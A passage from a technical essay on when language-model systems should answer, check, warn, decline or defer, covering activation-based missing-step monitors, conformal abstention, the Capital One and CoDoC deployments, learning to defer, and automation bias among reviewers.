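When a question has several hidden steps, the monitor has to combine several readings into one. Abdaljalil and colleagues faced a similar choice with written evidence. Their system splits a claim into conditions, checks each against the evidence, and takes its overall confidence from whichever essential condition has the clearest result. Applied to missing steps, that rule would let the monitor overlook one missing step because another was clearly present. Using the weakest reading seems better, since the answer depends on every step.

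### Why a blanket rule fails for memorised facts

The rule "abstain whenever a step is missing" is simple and beats always answering at $c = 4$, but it treats all 240 answers with a missing step as equally risky. Suppose 120 of them are well-known facts that the model has memorised whole, and 117 of these are right. The other 120 come from shortcuts and guesses, and only 63 of these are right. The totals are still 180 right and 60 wrong.

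At $c = 4$, giving the memorised answers adds $117 - 4 \times 3 = 105$ points, while giving the other answers loses 165. A system that could tell the two groups apart would score 665, against 560 for the blanket rule. Even at $c = 2$, where always answering beats the blanket rule, separating the groups raises the best score from 700 to 751.

A blanket rule of abstaining whenever an intermediate step is missing is wrong for memorised answers. The model can produce them without the step, so its absence is no reason to doubt them. The rule would also cause the most trouble on common questions that the model nearly always gets right, where users would least expect it.

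The groups are hard to tell apart. A developer could estimate the effect of a missing step separately for each type of question, or add a measure of how common the fact is in the training texts. The masking tests described earlier are less useful here because they can identify a shortcut but can't show whether it is reliable. Whether to abstain depends on how often answers of that kind are right, which a developer can learn only by grading them.

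### A system in use at a bank

*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Capital One, an American bank, already uses to withhold answers based on activations. Customer-support staff ask questions about the bank's internal procedures, a search engine retrieves relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. The system then runs the question, passages and answer through Llama 3.1 8B and records the activations at each token of the answer. A small network processes these activations in order and outputs a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold, staff don't see the answer.

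The researchers trained the small network on answers that experts had graded. The network had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for a score based on token probabilities. Its output is a general error score, which doesn't measure whether any particular step is present.

Without a threshold, 90% of the answers were right. At a threshold of 0.5, which Huang and colleagues highlight, the system withheld 29.9% of its answers, and 95% of those it displayed were right. The table converts their published figures into counts per 1,000 answers and gives scores, rounded to the nearest ten, under two different penalties for an error.

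| Threshold | Answers shown | Wrong among them | Score at $c = 4$ | Score at $c = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | −1,100 |
| 0.1 | 856 | 51 | 600 | −220 |
| 0.5 | 701 | 35 | 530 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 560 | 22 | 450 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 480 | 14 | 410 | 180 |

At $c = 4$, the best threshold in the table is 0.1. The rule derived above gives 0.80, but applying it directly to the score would be worse than having no filter, because the score isn't a probability. Answers that scored between 0.1 and 0.5 were right about nine times in ten, so the system would withhold many good answers to catch a few bad ones. Recalibrating the score would fix this without changing the network. If an error does 20 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the bank should be much stricter, and only the highest thresholds do better than showing no answers.

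The monitor is fast enough for live use. Reading layer 16 instead of the last layer, 32, cut the average delay from 206 to 127 milliseconds. The monitor still withheld about the same share of answers, and the rest were slightly more accurate. But the model has to run a second time after it finishes the answer, and a developer who switches to another model has to retrain the monitor. The bank's data are confidential, so other researchers can't check the results.

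### What conformal methods guarantee

A threshold that worked on 1,000 graded answers may do worse on the next 1,000. Conformal methods are statistical techniques that allow for this, and their guarantees hold even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) used one to limit how often a language model gives a wrong answer. In the standard version, the developer raises the confidence threshold until

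$$\frac{w+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of graded questions, $w$ is the number that the system answered wrongly at that threshold, and $\alpha$ is the chosen limit. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the system gets the next question wrong. If the system in the running example abstains on missing steps, $w$ is 40 and $n$ is 1,000, so it can promise a limit of 4.1%.

This is a limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. A system that answered only 80 of the 1,000 questions and got 40 wrong would meet it too, although half of its answers would be wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, therefore aim at the share of given answers that are right. Their method ranks the graded answers by an uncertainty score and sets the threshold at the score in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$,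 where $\alpha$ is now the share of questions the system may decline. A new question then gets an answer with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ and at most $1/(n+1)$ more. They combine this with the share of right answers that the threshold keeps, $1-\beta$, to get

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \ge \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}} \times \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n}$$

In the running example, if the score ranks the 760 answers with a visible step as the least uncertain, the formula guarantees that at least 94.6% of the given answers will be right, just below the 94.7% in the sample. The guarantee is slightly weaker than it seems, because the formula treats the model's accuracy on the graded questions as its true accuracy when it is only an estimate.

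The guarantee works with any uncertainty score, but a poor score makes it weak. Xu and colleagues improve their score using the model's activations. They measure how much the parts of the network thought to store facts change the model's internal state as it processes the question. A small change suggests that the model is answering without much relevant knowledge. This is fairly close to detecting a missing step, but it doesn't identify the missing fact. Across six question sets, an average of 75% of the answers the model gave were right, the best result among the methods they compared.

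Conformal guarantees hold on average over all questions, so they can fail badly for one group. In the running example, a system that always answers meets a guarantee of about 90% accuracy, yet a quarter of its answers with a missing step are wrong. A developer who wants a guarantee for those answers has to calibrate on them separately, with 240 graded answers instead of 1,000.

The guarantees also depend on exchangeability, the assumption that new questions come from the same mix as the graded ones, so that shuffling them together would make no difference. If users start asking about other subjects, the guarantees no longer hold. Moon's recalibrated threshold had no conformal guarantee, but it shows how badly a threshold can work when the questions change. When it was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and used on another at a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions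 and did worse than if it had declined them all. When the two sets were swapped, it was too cautious.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial fix. Its method trains a classifier to tell the new questions from the graded ones, then gives more weight to graded questions that resemble the new ones. This requires examples of the new questions but not their answers. In tests across many subjects, the method stayed within the promised error rate more reliably than the standard method.

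Reweighting can't help if the questions stay the same and the model changes. A new version may store different facts, take different shortcuts and represent "spider" in a form the old lens decodes less well. The developer then has to grade a new sample of answers and reset the threshold.

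## Checking, warning or declining: the options and the arguments

A system can do more with a questionable answer than show it or withhold it. If a monitor flags a missing step before the user sees a confident answer, the system can hold the answer briefly and deal with the step. It has five main options, apart from passing the question to a person or another system.

| Response | Example | Main cost | Where it helps most |
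|---|---|---|---|
| Write the step out and answer again | "The animal is a spider. Spiders have eight legs." | Computing and delay | The model used a shortcut but knows the facts |
| Look the step up | Search for the year Emma Stone was born | Delay, and errors in the source | The model guessed because it lacks a fact |
| Answer with a specific warning | "The United States, but I haven't confirmed her birth year" | Right answers become less useful | A shortcut is likely and the system can't check it |
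| Ask the user | "What is the name of the medicine?" | The user's time | Only the user has the missing fact |
| Decline | "I don't know" | Right answers are lost | The model probably guessed and an error would be costly |

Nothing needs fixing if the model memorised the whole fact, worked out the step in a form the lens can't read, or was doing an automatic task. Writing the step out usually does little harm in these cases, because the model should reach the same answer.

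### Writing the step out

If the model writes "The animal is a spider" before giving the number of legs, it has to produce the word that the lens failed to find. Both the model and the user can then read that word in the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space during mathematics problems. Accuracy fell far less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered the same problems directly. A written result no longer has to stay in the J-space until the model needs it. Part of the difference may come from the experiment's design, since the suppression method spares words that the model is about to write.

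A model's written working can differ from what happened inside the model, so the second answer matters more here than the explanation. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested how much a second answer helps. They asked nine models 1,433 multi-step questions from six collections, without giving them access to outside sources. They also split each question into sub-questions and checked every split by hand. For example, "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" becomes three questions, about the founding members, their capitals, and which capital is furthest north.

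Each model answered the original question directly, then answered it again with all the sub-questions laid out in one prompt. Finally, it answered the sub-questions one at a time in separate prompts, each with the earlier answers filled in. These prompts never include the original question, which makes shortcuts much harder. For the spider question, the second prompt would be "How many legs does a spider have?", with no mention of webs.

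| Model and question set | Direct answer | Sub-questions together | Sub-questions one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Bamboogle | 45.5% | 72.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MuSiQue | 24.5% | 34.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.1, Bamboogle | 84.6% | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |

Llama improved a lot, while GPT-5.1 hardly improved and sometimes got worse. Madhwal and colleagues suspect that the strongest models have already internalised the reasoning that the sub-questions spell out. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.1 is that they ran it with its reasoning setting on medium, so it could work through the steps before giving even its "direct" answers. Their results therefore provide little evidence of how much writing out the steps would help a strong model that had answered without writing any reasoning, which is the case that matters for missing steps.

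The second answer also helps detect errors. Madhwal and colleagues had the system reply "I don't know" whenever the direct answer and the step-by-step answer differed in meaning. Their published figures for GPT-5.1 on HotpotQA, another of the question sets, imply that 737 of 1,000 direct answers would be right, and that the method would withhold about 180 of the 263 wrong answers and about 70 of the right ones. This would raise accuracy among the answers shown from 74% to 89%.

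Asking the model "Are you sure?" usually worked less well than the disagreement method. On HotpotQA, asking had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the disagreement method with all the sub-questions in one prompt. On CRAG, asking did better (0.74 against 0.67) because GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways, and the disagreement method can't catch a repeated error. On both sets, withholding an answer if either test failed did better than using one test alone.

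The method uses 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, compared with 1.3 times for asking "Are you sure?". A missing-step monitor could reduce token use by limiting the checks to answers it flags. If it flagged 24% of answers, as in the running example, average token use would be about 2.1 times that of answering directly. The monitor also makes the sub-questions easier to write, because someone has already had to name the expected steps.

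A disagreement can suggest why the step was missing but doesn't establish it. In one case, a model gave the right answer directly and then failed to recall the intermediate facts. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that it had used a shortcut, though it could also have memorised the answer. A system that declined after this disagreement would withhold a right answer. More often, the model didn't know enough. In 67% of the disagreements they examined in the strongest models, both answers were wrong.

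### What a check is worth

In the running example, 60 of the 240 answers with a missing step are wrong. At $c = 4$, always answering scores 500 and abstaining when a step is missing scores 560. Suppose instead that the AI checks those 240 answers, and that each check deducts 0.1 points. If checking corrects 40 of the 60 wrong answers without spoiling any right ones, the 240 answers score $220 - 4 \times 20 - 24 = 116$. The other 760 still score 560, so the total is 676.

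More generally, if a system checks $n$ answers at a cost of $k$ each, corrects $f$ of them and spoils $s$, its gain over showing the original answers is

$$(1+c)(f-s) - kn$$

Here that is $5 \times 40 - 24 = 176$. Each spoiled answer lowers the score by 5 points, so a check that spoiled 24 of the 180 right answers would do worse than abstaining.

Even a good check can score lower than abstaining. At $c = 12$, checking scores 196 and abstaining scores 240. After the check, 92% of the flagged answers are right, but the threshold at this value of $c$ is slightly higher.

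A model that relies on its own memory would probably correct fewer than 40 of 60 errors. Suppose instead that its second answer differs from the first in 50 of the 240 cases. The first answer is right in 10 of these, the second is right in 7, and both are wrong in the other 33 (66%), close to the 67% that Madhwal and colleagues found. The score at $c = 4$ then depends on what the system does with the 50 disagreements.

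| Response to a disagreement | Total score |
|---|---|
| Show the second answer | 461 |
| Show the first answer | 476 |
| Decline | 626 |

Replacing the first answer with the second does worse than never checking, although the second looks more careful. If both answers are wrong in two-thirds of disagreements, neither can be right in more than a third of them. Declining is then better unless a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good. So a written check from memory is most useful for deciding when to decline, at least in strong models. Correcting most of the errors usually requires information the model doesn't have.

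### Looking up, warning, asking and declining

A system can look up the missing step. Finding the linking fact may be enough, since the models that Detkov and colleagues tested combined two facts every time the prompt contained both. A missing-step monitor helps more with this than a general error probe, because it identifies what to search for. In the Olympic question about Emma Stone, the system needs her birth year, 1988, which is simpler to search for than the whole question. The main drawbacks are delay and the chance that the source is wrong. Some systems can't search, for example because they run on a phone or handle private data.

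If the system can't check the step, it can still show the answer with a warning. "The United States, but I haven't confirmed her birth year" gives the user something specific to check, while "I may be wrong" applies to every answer. The warning also has to be true, and "I skipped a step" could be false because the step may have happened without the lens detecting it. "I haven't confirmed the year" is accurate as long as the system hasn't checked it.

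The value of a warning depends on whether users act on it. Suppose a right answer with a warning earns 0.8 points instead of 1, and a wrong one loses 2 instead of 4 because some users check. The 240 flagged answers then score $180 \times 0.8 - 60 \times 2 = 24$, for a total of 584, which is slightly better than declining. If users ignore the warnings, the total falls back to 500 or below. Users might well learn to ignore them, since three out of four warnings in this example would accompany right answers.

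A monitor should decide when to warn, because the model's own confidence is a poor guide. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions followed the models' accuracy. On other subjects, they mostly followed how strongly the model favoured one answer over the rest. A model that takes a confident shortcut strongly favours one answer, so it would probably predict success and give no warning.

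Asking the user makes sense only if the user has the missing fact. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has an example in which a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. In the approved reply, the model asks for the name of the medicine. Asking the user which animal spins webs would make no sense, because the user came to the assistant for that kind of fact. OpenAI tells its models to check the context and trusted sources first, and to ask only if they are still uncertain. When the ambiguity is trivial, it prefers that the model state an assumption and answer. For example, a model asked about colleges in Rochester should list those in New York and offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester.

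Declining is the last resort, because it withholds memorised facts along with bad guesses. It makes most sense when an error would be serious, no check is available and the user couldn't act on a warning. Even then, the system can give the user any part of the answer it has confirmed, such as Emma Stone's birth year.

### What the user is owed

These scores leave out what people are entitled to expect when somebody tells them something. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert only what they know. People routinely respond to a claim with "How do you know?", which would be an odd challenge if speakers didn't need to know. High probability doesn't seem to be enough. If your friend has one ticket in a huge lottery, it is almost certain to lose, but until you hear the result, it would be wrong to tell her flatly that it has lost.

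On this view, a 99% answer probability isn't enough to justify stating an answer outright. A user who reads "The United States" will assume that the assistant has some basis for it, but a link between an actress and her country is a weak one. Philosophers dispute whether language models can know or assert anything, but the argument depends only on users relying on a model's answers as they would on a person's.

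One reply is that people know many things without going through the steps. Alvin Goldman argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't describe the process. Most adults know that 7 × 8 is 56 without adding anything up, and a chess grandmaster often sees a strong move before calculating why it works. By this standard, a model's answer of "8" is as justified when the model recalls it from a good text about spiders as when it retrieves "spider" first. Williamson's norm doesn't require a visible step either, because people can know a fact just by remembering it.

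This defends memorised facts much better than it defends shortcuts. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), Goldman himself discussed a driver who sees a real barn in an area full of barn façades. The driver is right that it's a barn, but would have thought the same of any of the façades, so most people hesitate to call it knowledge. The Johansson shortcut has the same problem, since it works for her but fails for Stone. A grandmaster, by contrast, has tested such intuitions over thousands of games and can usually check a move by calculation when needed.

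Another difficulty is deciding which process to judge, which philosophers call the generality problem. In the running example, a single "8" with a missing step belongs to a group that is right 90% of the time (all confident answers) and to one that is right 75% of the time (those with a missing step). Sorting the second group by source gives narrower groups, with memorised facts right 97.5% of the time and shortcuts and guesses right 52.5% of the time. An appeal to reliability cannot settle the question until somebody chooses the group. The most defensible choice seems to be the narrowest group for which the developer has enough graded answers, since it comes closest to the user's question.

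Defenders of answering can also object that the lottery standard is too strict. Everything a language model writes rests on probabilities, so the standard might rule out "8" even when the lens detects "spider". Some philosophers prefer a weaker norm. Jennifer Lackey argued in *Norms of Assertion* (2007) that a speaker need only say what it is reasonable to believe. Refusals also do harm, since someone refused a correct answer about a medicine may turn to a worse source or get no answer.

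The harm from refusals is a strong argument against declining, but a weak one against checking, since a user who waits a few seconds still gets an answer. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether the model's method also works on similar questions, which a developer can test. If the answers stay right when the developer replaces Johansson with other actors from several countries, the missing year is little reason for concern. If errors appear, the original answer was right partly by luck, and the assistant should check the answer or warn the user. In either case, an assistant that recalled an answer shouldn't claim to have worked it out when the user asks how it knows.

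### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should handle uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists being calibrated and transparent among the constitution's standards of honesty. Anthropic also writes in the constitution that it considers the risks of excessive caution as real as those of harm or dishonesty.

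Together, these aims count against both simple policies in the running example. If Anthropic knew that only 75% of answers with a missing step were right, presenting them as near certain would be hard to call calibrated. Withholding all 240 answers to avoid 60 errors looks like the excessive caution the company warns against. A check would serve both aims, and so would a warning if no check were available.

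OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it says the new version is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is supporting people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI wants its models to raise considerations a user may have overlooked, without replacing the user's judgment with their own, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The passage is about decisions such as sending an angry email, so it applies only indirectly to factual questions. It still gives some support to warnings, because a user who sees both the answer and the doubt can decide how to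 use them.

The 2025 edition gives more specific advice on uncertainty, though Mowshowitz considers it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. As a rule of thumb, a model should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does, and it should be more explicit when the doubt and possible harm are greater. It should normally use ordinary language instead of percentages, so "I haven't confirmed her birth year" fits the advice better than "75% likely". In one example, a model gives a flawed solution to a hard mathematics problem but names the assumption it isn't sure about. OpenAI treats this as a minor fault, but it treats the same kind of error without a warning as a violation, along with the reply "This question is too hard for me".

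In that edition, OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The scores used above for warnings follow the same order. But the ranking doesn't measure how much better each outcome is than the next, so we can't use it to decide whether an AI should give an answer that has a 75% chance of being right.

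Models don't always follow the guidance they are given. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced a new section of the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking's compliance with the Spec as a whole was 87%. The developer would also have to pass the lens's reading to the model so that it could express doubt about a missing step, or have the monitor add the warning.

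A pair of examples about MD5 hashes in the 2025 edition comes very close to the problem of missing steps. An MD5 hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a text by a long fixed procedure. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may have memorised it. OpenAI lets the model state this hash outright and counts adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. For the hash of "gremlin", which the model is unlikely to have memorised, the approved reply is that the model isn't sure and the user should run a dedicated tool. A monitor looking for the steps of the calculation would presumably find none in either case, yet OpenAI wants a confident answer only for "hello".

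## Handing the question to a human or another system

A system defers when it passes a question to someone or something else, such as a doctor, a support specialist or a larger model. It needs an estimate of how likely its own answer is to be right to decide whether to abstain or defer. Deferral also requires an estimate of how likely the recipient is to answer the same question correctly, because even a doubtful answer can be better than the one that replaces it.

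Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a melanoma detector that is unreliable on an unpigmented form of the disease. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that form, patients do better when the model answers, although a referral rule based only on its own uncertainty would send those cases to the doctor. With other illnesses, the doctor may know more than the model or be able to order extra tests, and the system should then refer cases even when it is fairly confident.

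### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues express this difference in the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the system passes on question $i$ and 0 if it answers. A system that learns to abstain minimises

$$\sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell_{\text{model},i} + s_i\,\gamma\big]$$

where $\ell_{\text{model},i}$ is the loss from the model's answer and $\gamma$ is a fixed penalty for passing. A system that learns to defer minimises

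$$\sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell_{\text{model},i} + s_i\,\ell_{\text{human},i}\big]$$

When a system hands a question to a human or another system, the penalty for abstaining is the recipient's loss on that question instead of a fixed amount. Madras and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to abstaining with a fixed penalty if the recipient does equally well on every question, for example by never making a mistake.

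Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for deferring when all errors are equally bad. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right and the expert's has probability $h$, the system should defer when $h \ge p$. If the effort of asking the expert counts as $k$ errors, the system should defer when $h - k \ge p$.

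They also found a loss that leads to this rule in training. The network treats "defer" as one more possible answer. If it gives probability $q_y$ to the right answer and $q_{\text{defer}}$ to deferring, the loss on one example is

$$-\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[\text{expert right}]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

The second term applies only to examples the expert got right, so the network learns to defer where the expert is reliable. Training both decisions together also lets a small model concentrate on the cases the expert finds hard. A developer with a language model that is already trained would more likely leave it unchanged and estimate $p$ and $h$ separately.

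### CoDoC

Google DeepMind's CoDoC decides when to refer a medical image from a diagnostic AI to a clinician. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) trained it on past cases, using the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or other test. CoDoC estimates whether the AI or clinicians do better at each score, and refers new cases with scores where clinicians do better. It smooths these estimates because small datasets contain so few cancers that many different thresholds would fit the data equally well.

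The main test used past scans of 25,856 women from the UK's breast screening programme, in which two people read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the system clears.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, no AI | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
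| CoDoC, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

CoDoC also reduced the number of human readings by about two-thirds. The researchers report a 25% reduction in false alarms, although the rates in the table imply about 20%.

The gains depend on the AI and the humans making different mistakes. In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI systems, but the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the scores could have significantly improved results for the other two. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a later paper on grading liver scarring, reports that the radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at early scarring. Combining them cut the radiologists' assessments by 74–92%.

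The published version of CoDoC would not help much with missing steps. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that it typically accepts the AI's opinion when the score is very high or very low and refers the cases in between to a human. A confident answer with a missing step would therefore go straight to the user. A developer could fix this by comparing the model's accuracy with that of humans separately for answers with and without the step, but that requires human answers to many questions on which the step is missing.

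### Routing to a stronger model

The recipient can also be another model. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that could make this decision before the first model has written its answer. The probe is a small network that reads the activations for the question at one middle layer and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. It runs while the model starts writing, and takes less than 0.1% of the computation needed for one token. If it predicts a correct answer, the user gets the model's answer with no delay. Otherwise, the system can start again with a stronger model or a search.

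On Qwen2.5 7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87 across four question sets when it read only the question, and 0.87 to 0.94 when it also read the answer. On trivia questions, dropping the 20% with the lowest probe scores raised the model's accuracy from 85.7% to 91.6%, and dropping 40% raised it to 95.6%. The 85.7% figure is doubtful because the same paper elsewhere gives the model's accuracy on this question set as 56.7%.

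Bhatnagar and colleagues publish no results from routing questions to a second model, so the accuracy and cost figures for the combined system are estimates. If their trivia figures are right, the first model gets about 62% of the dropped questions right. A stronger model that got 85% of them right would raise overall accuracy from 85.7% to 90.3%. If the stronger model cost ten times as much per question, the combined system would cost about 2.8 times as much as the first model alone, while sending every question to the stronger model would cost ten times as much.

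The probe may not detect the errors that matter most here. Bhatnagar and colleagues say it can detect a lack of knowledge, but not faulty reasoning or false beliefs learned from training data. It might therefore detect a guess about Emma Stone's Olympic host country but miss a confident shortcut from "actress" to "United States". A missing-step monitor could complement the probe, since the lens can also be applied to the question before the answer begins.

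Routing can also happen partway through an answer. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with 7 billion while it was still writing. With the same resources, this worked better than deciding after the answer was finished. The signal used to predict success also became more accurate as the answer progressed.

### What a referral is worth

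In the running example, the model got 180 of the 240 questions with a missing step right. Suppose the system instead refers all 240 to humans, who get 90% of them right, and loses 0.5 points per referral. At $c = 4$, these questions score $216 - 4 \times 24 - 120 = 0$, so the total is 560, the same as abstaining. Referral therefore beats abstaining only if the system loses less than 0.5 points per referral.

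More generally, the highest price worth paying is the value of the human's answer minus the value of the best alternative, which is either showing the model's answer or abstaining:

$$k_{\max} = \big[(1+c)h - c\big] - \max\big(0,\ (1+c)p - c\big)$$

With $h = 0.9$ and $p = 0.75$, this gives:

| Cost of an error, $c$ | Best option without referral | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Show the answer | 0.45 |
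| 3 | Show it or abstain | 0.60 |
| 4 | Abstain | 0.50 |
| 8 | Abstain | 0.10 |
| 12 | Abstain | None |

Referral is most valuable when showing the answer and abstaining are equally good. At $c = 12$, humans who are wrong one time in ten aren't reliable enough to justify referral, even if they work for free, unless they can also abstain.

It often makes sense to check an answer before referring it. In the earlier example of a written check from memory, the two answers disagreed on 50 of the 240 questions, and declining those gave a total of 626. If each referral subtracts 0.2 from the total, sending those 50 to a human raises it to 641, while sending all 240 without a check gives 632. The humans may do worse on those 50, which are probably harder, but referring them still gives a higher total than declining them if the humans get more than 84% right.

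A missing step alone is therefore not a good reason to refer a question. The monitor should use the combined probability described earlier and refer the question only if the human's expected advantage outweighs the drawbacks of referral.

Letting the model decide when to hand over a question would be risky. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight language models predict human decisions about loans, hotel bookings, online comments and films. The models saw how accurate a prediction of that kind usually was, then chose whether to act on their own prediction or pass the case to a human. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to pass when accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano when it was 91%. When an error counted as four times as bad as a referral, GPT-5-mini made the better choice 65% of the time. This rose to 87% when the researchers told it this ratio and let it reason for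 longer.

### When reviewers trust a wrong answer

These calculations assume that the human's accuracy stays at 90% whatever the system shows. In practice, people who see a machine's answer often adopt it even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

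The review cautions against applying the figures to ordinary practice because the suggestions were fake and the error rate was high. But a queue of answers with missing steps would also differ from ordinary practice. In the running example, 25% of those answers are wrong, close to the 30% in the later part of the experiment.

Suppose humans working alone would correctly answer 95% of the 180 questions the model got right and 75% of the 60 it got wrong, or 90% overall. Now suppose they see the model's answers first. They agree with every right answer, but their accuracy on the 60 questions it got wrong falls to 45%, about the level of the very experienced radiologists. Overall accuracy drops to 86%, and the largest deduction worth accepting for a referral at $c = 4$ falls from 0.5 to 0.31. If their accuracy on those 60 questions falls to 20%, as it did for the inexperienced radiologists, referral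 is no better than abstaining even with no deduction.

People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which AI-trained doctors could choose whether to consult a language model's advice. The control group, whose advice was error-free, scored 84.9%. Doctors whose advice contained errors scored 14 percentage points lower.

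Humans may also be less accurate than the model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Models have improved a lot since, so a developer shouldn't assume that a general practitioner will correct a current model's answers. But these scores are averages over whole cases. Physicians may still do better than the model on the answers with a missing step, and a developer would have to grade both on those answers to find out.

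### What the reviewer should see

Hiding the model's answer avoids automation bias, but it also discards useful information. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, note that experts may rely too much on a machine's decision when they see it, but get no help with the cases it defers to them. They propose giving experts guidance without a suggested decision. This approach suits a missing step well, because the monitor can flag what the reviewer should check without revealing the answer.

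For the question about Emma Stone, the first screen could show only the question and the task "Find Emma Stone's year of birth." The reviewer looks it up, works out the host country and enters "South Korea". The second screen then shows the model's answer, "United States", and its reliability. This figure should be the combined probability, such as 75%, because the model's original 99% would encourage the reviewer to accept the model's answer. The reviewer can then keep their own answer, change it or return the question unanswered.

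A small study supports asking for the human's answer first. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, had 20 biomedical researchers interpret the 30 spinal scan reports on which a language model was least certain. If a participant's answer differed from the model's, the participant saw the model's best reason for and against the diagnosis, along with a probability, and could change the answer. Every participant became more accurate, and the guidance helped them whether the mistake was theirs or the model's. But the researchers didn't test whether telling participants only that the model's answer was different would have worked as well.

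How the system announces a referral matters too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people's accuracy on wildlife conservation data changed significantly depending on whether they saw the AI's prediction and whether they knew it had deferred. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding doubtful predictions protected clinicians from some of the AI's errors, but clinicians who knew the AI had abstained missed significantly more conditions. CoDoC's tests could not reveal an effect like this, because the clinicians had given their opinions before CoDoC existed.

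No published experiment has tested whether seeing a lens's reading helps reviewers. The best argument for showing the reading is that it makes the answer easier to check. A birth year is already easy to verify, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people rely on a machine more when its output is hard to verify. The review also warns that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

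The evidence on written reasoning is also mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 101 radiologists no help or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis alone, a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation, or a list of five possible diagnoses. Compared with no help, step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, and a diagnosis alone raised it by 5, which could have been chance. But when GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step explanations, 25–31% of the time with a diagnosis alone, and 63–80% of the time when the wrong diagnosis was at the top of a list. So the steps didn't clearly make GPT-4's errors easier to spot, and some of their benefit may have come from the diagnoses being right slightly more often in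 that format.

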